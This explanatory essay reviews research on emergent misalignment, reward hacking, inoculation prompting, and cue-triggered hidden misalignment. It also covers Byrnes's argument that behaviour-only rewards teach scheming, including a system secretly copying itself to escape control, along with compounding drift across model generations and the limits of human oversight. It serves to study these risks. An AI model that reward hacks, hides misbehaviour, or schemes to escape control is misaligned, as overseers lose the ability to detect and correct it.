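A model that learns to exploit one evaluator might also behave badly in unrelated situations. Some experiments have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow task changes its behaviour much more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

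MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, found a similar effect at Anthropic in models that were not trained on examples chosen to be harmful. The models were trained with reinforcement learning in a realistic production set-up. They wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and the grader saw only the answer. Models that learned to reward hack also misbehaved on other tests, including ordinary chat, realistic coding sessions and agentic scenarios, where a model acts over several steps. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the study and follow it up in *Conditional misalignment*.

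The researchers tried two main remedies:

- **Safety training on chat-like prompts.** This brought misbehaviour on chat-like tests down to zero. On some agentic tests, however, up to 70% of the original effect remained.
- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, an added instruction presents reward hacking as acceptable, and the tests leave the instruction out. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

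Giving a model permission to cheat can make it safer. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the instruction breaks this association. The timing of the instruction matters. When the researchers added it to finished attempts and trained a model to imitate those attempts, the model still misbehaved, especially on agentic tests. Inoculation prompting limits the wider damage from a hack but does not repair the evaluator. Anthropic has started to use the technique when training Claude.

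Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether such remedies remove the misbehaviour or only hide it. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, applied a remedy, and asked questions unrelated to coding. Some prompts were ordinary, and others contained a cue from the training data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a cue |
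|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Adding the harmless chats at the end removed nearly all of the misalignment, whereas mixing them in mostly hid it. Inoculation prompting also left some misalignment hidden. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made this acceptable. When they repeated the instruction in the test, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the model had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written-out reasoning as well as answers cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. In MacDiarmid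 and colleagues' set-up, the model trained on its own answers and written-out reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked so well there.

These follow-up experiments used small-scale fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so the percentages may not carry over to production training. The general finding is still a problem for generated objectives, because a tester looking for hidden misbehaviour has to guess the cue that triggers it, and the cue comes from whatever went wrong in training. If a model wrote a faulty evaluator and nobody noticed, the tester would not know which cue to try.

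This makes the third link the best supported of the later ones, but it does not show that every hack leads to wider misbehaviour. In the puzzle and grid-world experiments, the models learned exploits, but the researchers did not test for wider misbehaviour.

### Does judging only behaviour lead to scheming?

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the third link will eventually produce a much worse problem called scheming, in which a system pretends to cooperate while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do serious harm. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible actions or on the state of the world. Almost every reward in the field fits this description, including those that Eureka and similar systems generate.

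The argument has three steps:

1. No evaluator catches every violation. Training therefore penalises getting caught, and sometimes rewards a violation that nobody noticed.
2. "Follow the rules unless you can get away with it" earns more reward than "follow the rules", so a capable learner moves towards it.
3. This tendency generalises. A secret copy of the system on the internet, with money and computing power, would help with almost any goal, so the system would make one if it were sure of not being caught.

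A simple calculation supports the second step. Suppose breaking a rule gains 1 point and getting caught costs 10. If the chance of getting caught is p, breaking the rule pays on average when:

> (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 > 0, which means p < 1 ÷ 11

A system that can estimate p earns the most reward by breaking the rule whenever p is below about 9%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to about 1% but does not remove it. The calculation does not show that training will find this policy, and Byrnes agrees that training often misses the best one.

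He also limits the argument to future AI that learns and plans somewhat as a human brain does, and to future language models that owe most of their ability to reinforcement learning. He does not think it describes today's language models, which learn most of what they know by predicting text, but he regards the lying and cheating of models trained with automatic verifiers as a worrying sign.

One objection is that developers could set traps, offering the system fake chances to misbehave and penalising it for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes, which teaches him to choose his moment rather than to enjoy prison. He recommends traps as a check, but not as the main way to make a system safe.

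Readers raised two stronger objections in the comments. The first was that AI assistants could help supervise the system being trained. The assistants would only need to be good enough that the system could not systematically exploit them, and each trustworthy generation could help supervise the next. Byrnes revised his post in response to this discussion, but he still holds that occasional undetected violations would teach the system the wrong lesson. The second objection was that current training rewards results over a fairly short period, so it would not reward a plan to gain power that succeeds much later. Byrnes replied that people make plans far longer than anything they have been rewarded for, and gave his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan as an example. This reply is more convincing for a brain-like system than for a language model trained on short tasks.

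Byrnes proposes designing rewards that also depend on what is happening inside the system, as he thinks human social instincts do. Another commenter pointed out that a system might learn to fake the internal signal too, and Byrnes partly agreed. Even a flawless reward might not be enough. In *Reward Function Design*, he notes that a planning system judges a new plan by its own learned estimate of the reward, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The true reward corrects the estimate only after the system has acted, which is too late if the plan was to change the reward function.

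The argument is right that rewards based on behaviour have a weakness, but its conclusion depends on kinds of AI that do not yet exist. It supports the claim that this might happen better than the claim that it will.

### Would the flaws build up from one model to the next?

Anthropic says that rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control. It says models might instead be good enough at alignment research to prevent this, and that it is very uncertain which would happen.

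A small model shows what the answer depends on. Let drift be some measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved from what its developers intended. Suppose a share r of one generation's drift gets through to the next, and new errors add an amount d each time:

> next drift = r × current drift + d

If r is 0.5 and d is 1, the drift levels off at 2. If r is instead 1.2, so that each model exaggerates the flaws it inherits, the drift is about 26 after ten generations and keeps growing. Checks that do not depend on the earlier model lower r, while a model that writes both the objective and the checks could raise it. The value of r is unknown and may change as models become more capable.

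Existing systems test only parts of this. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes MASS, a system that trains a model and then uses the updated model to do the work, improve the workflow and evaluate the results. It ran for only two cycles, too few to reveal a trend. Another system in the survey, MetaRSI, revises its own procedures but keeps the evaluation protected. According to the survey, a gain may come from extra computing power or some other change made at the same time. For the same reason, it would be hard to attribute a harmful change to an earlier model's objective.

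Improvements do not always build up over repeated rounds. Weng describes STOP, a 2023 system in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the program that it used to improve other programs. Average performance rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The measure of success stayed fixed in STOP, so the experiment provides little evidence about a loop that can also rewrite its goals.

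### Could people correct the drift in time?

In most fields, people find mistakes by acting on their results and seeing what happens. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is unsafe with a very capable model, because people may find out by deploying it that the safety assessment was wrong.

Speed makes correction harder. If people spent the same total time reviewing eight times as much code, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck. The reason is Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole:

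> overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

Here a is the share of the original work that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If models speed up 90% of the work a hundredfold and people still do the rest, the whole process is about nine times faster. However fast the models become, it can never be more than ten times faster. A developer in a hurry would therefore gain the most speed by cutting the human share, which increasingly consists of checking.

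People might also stay in the loop but have little influence. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the situation to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. He argues that if experienced judges already tend to defer to simple programs, reviewers would find it very hard to contradict a superhuman AI that vouched for its even more capable successor. He also doubts that AI could take over all of alignment research, because people would first have to build the system that did so, and get that last piece of their alignment work right.

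These are reasons for concern rather than measured results. The fifth link is hard to test safely because a full test would involve allowing a loss of control.

### The case that automation makes AI safer

The same tools could help people correct problems faster. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another version of their study with a monitor, reports that the agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. The methods usually reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations too, although nobody had selected them for that. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour.

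Cheating was also rare in that study, and none of the confirmed cases became a reported method. If this held for more important work, the second link would often break. Weak research judgement also limits the chain. Epoch AI's agents could not match a recent human invention, and Weng's list of current failings includes declaring success on noisy results and running experiments that do not answer the question. A model with these weaknesses is unlikely to design a much more capable successor alone. But the weaknesses also cause unintentional errors, so they slow the loop without making its objectives more reliable.

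Chen and colleagues qualify their optimism by acknowledging that their agents need a benchmark to improve on, so the agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has discovered. They add that some serious failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Anthropic also questions how long weak judgement will remain a limit. Most progress in AI comes from many small improvements, which models already handle well, and they may yet learn research taste as they have learned other skills they once lacked.

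### Proposals to slow the loop

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors, which design theirs in turn. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with it. The proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to gaining a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems. He thinks they varied so much because the members were imagining very different outcomes.

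Anthropic supports having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. It expects that it would pause if other leading developers also paused and everyone could verify this. An agreement would have to cover several countries and specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification is the hardest part, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic thinks that one company could pause immediately, but that this would be much less useful because it would mainly change which company leads.

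Some people at the October meeting described the choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started, yet each developer gains by starting, no matter what the others do. Others disputed this. If developers would start only for fear of being left behind, reliable verification that rivals are holding back could be enough to keep everyone from starting. Verification would not be enough in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agreement would also need penalties that outweigh the gain from breaking it.
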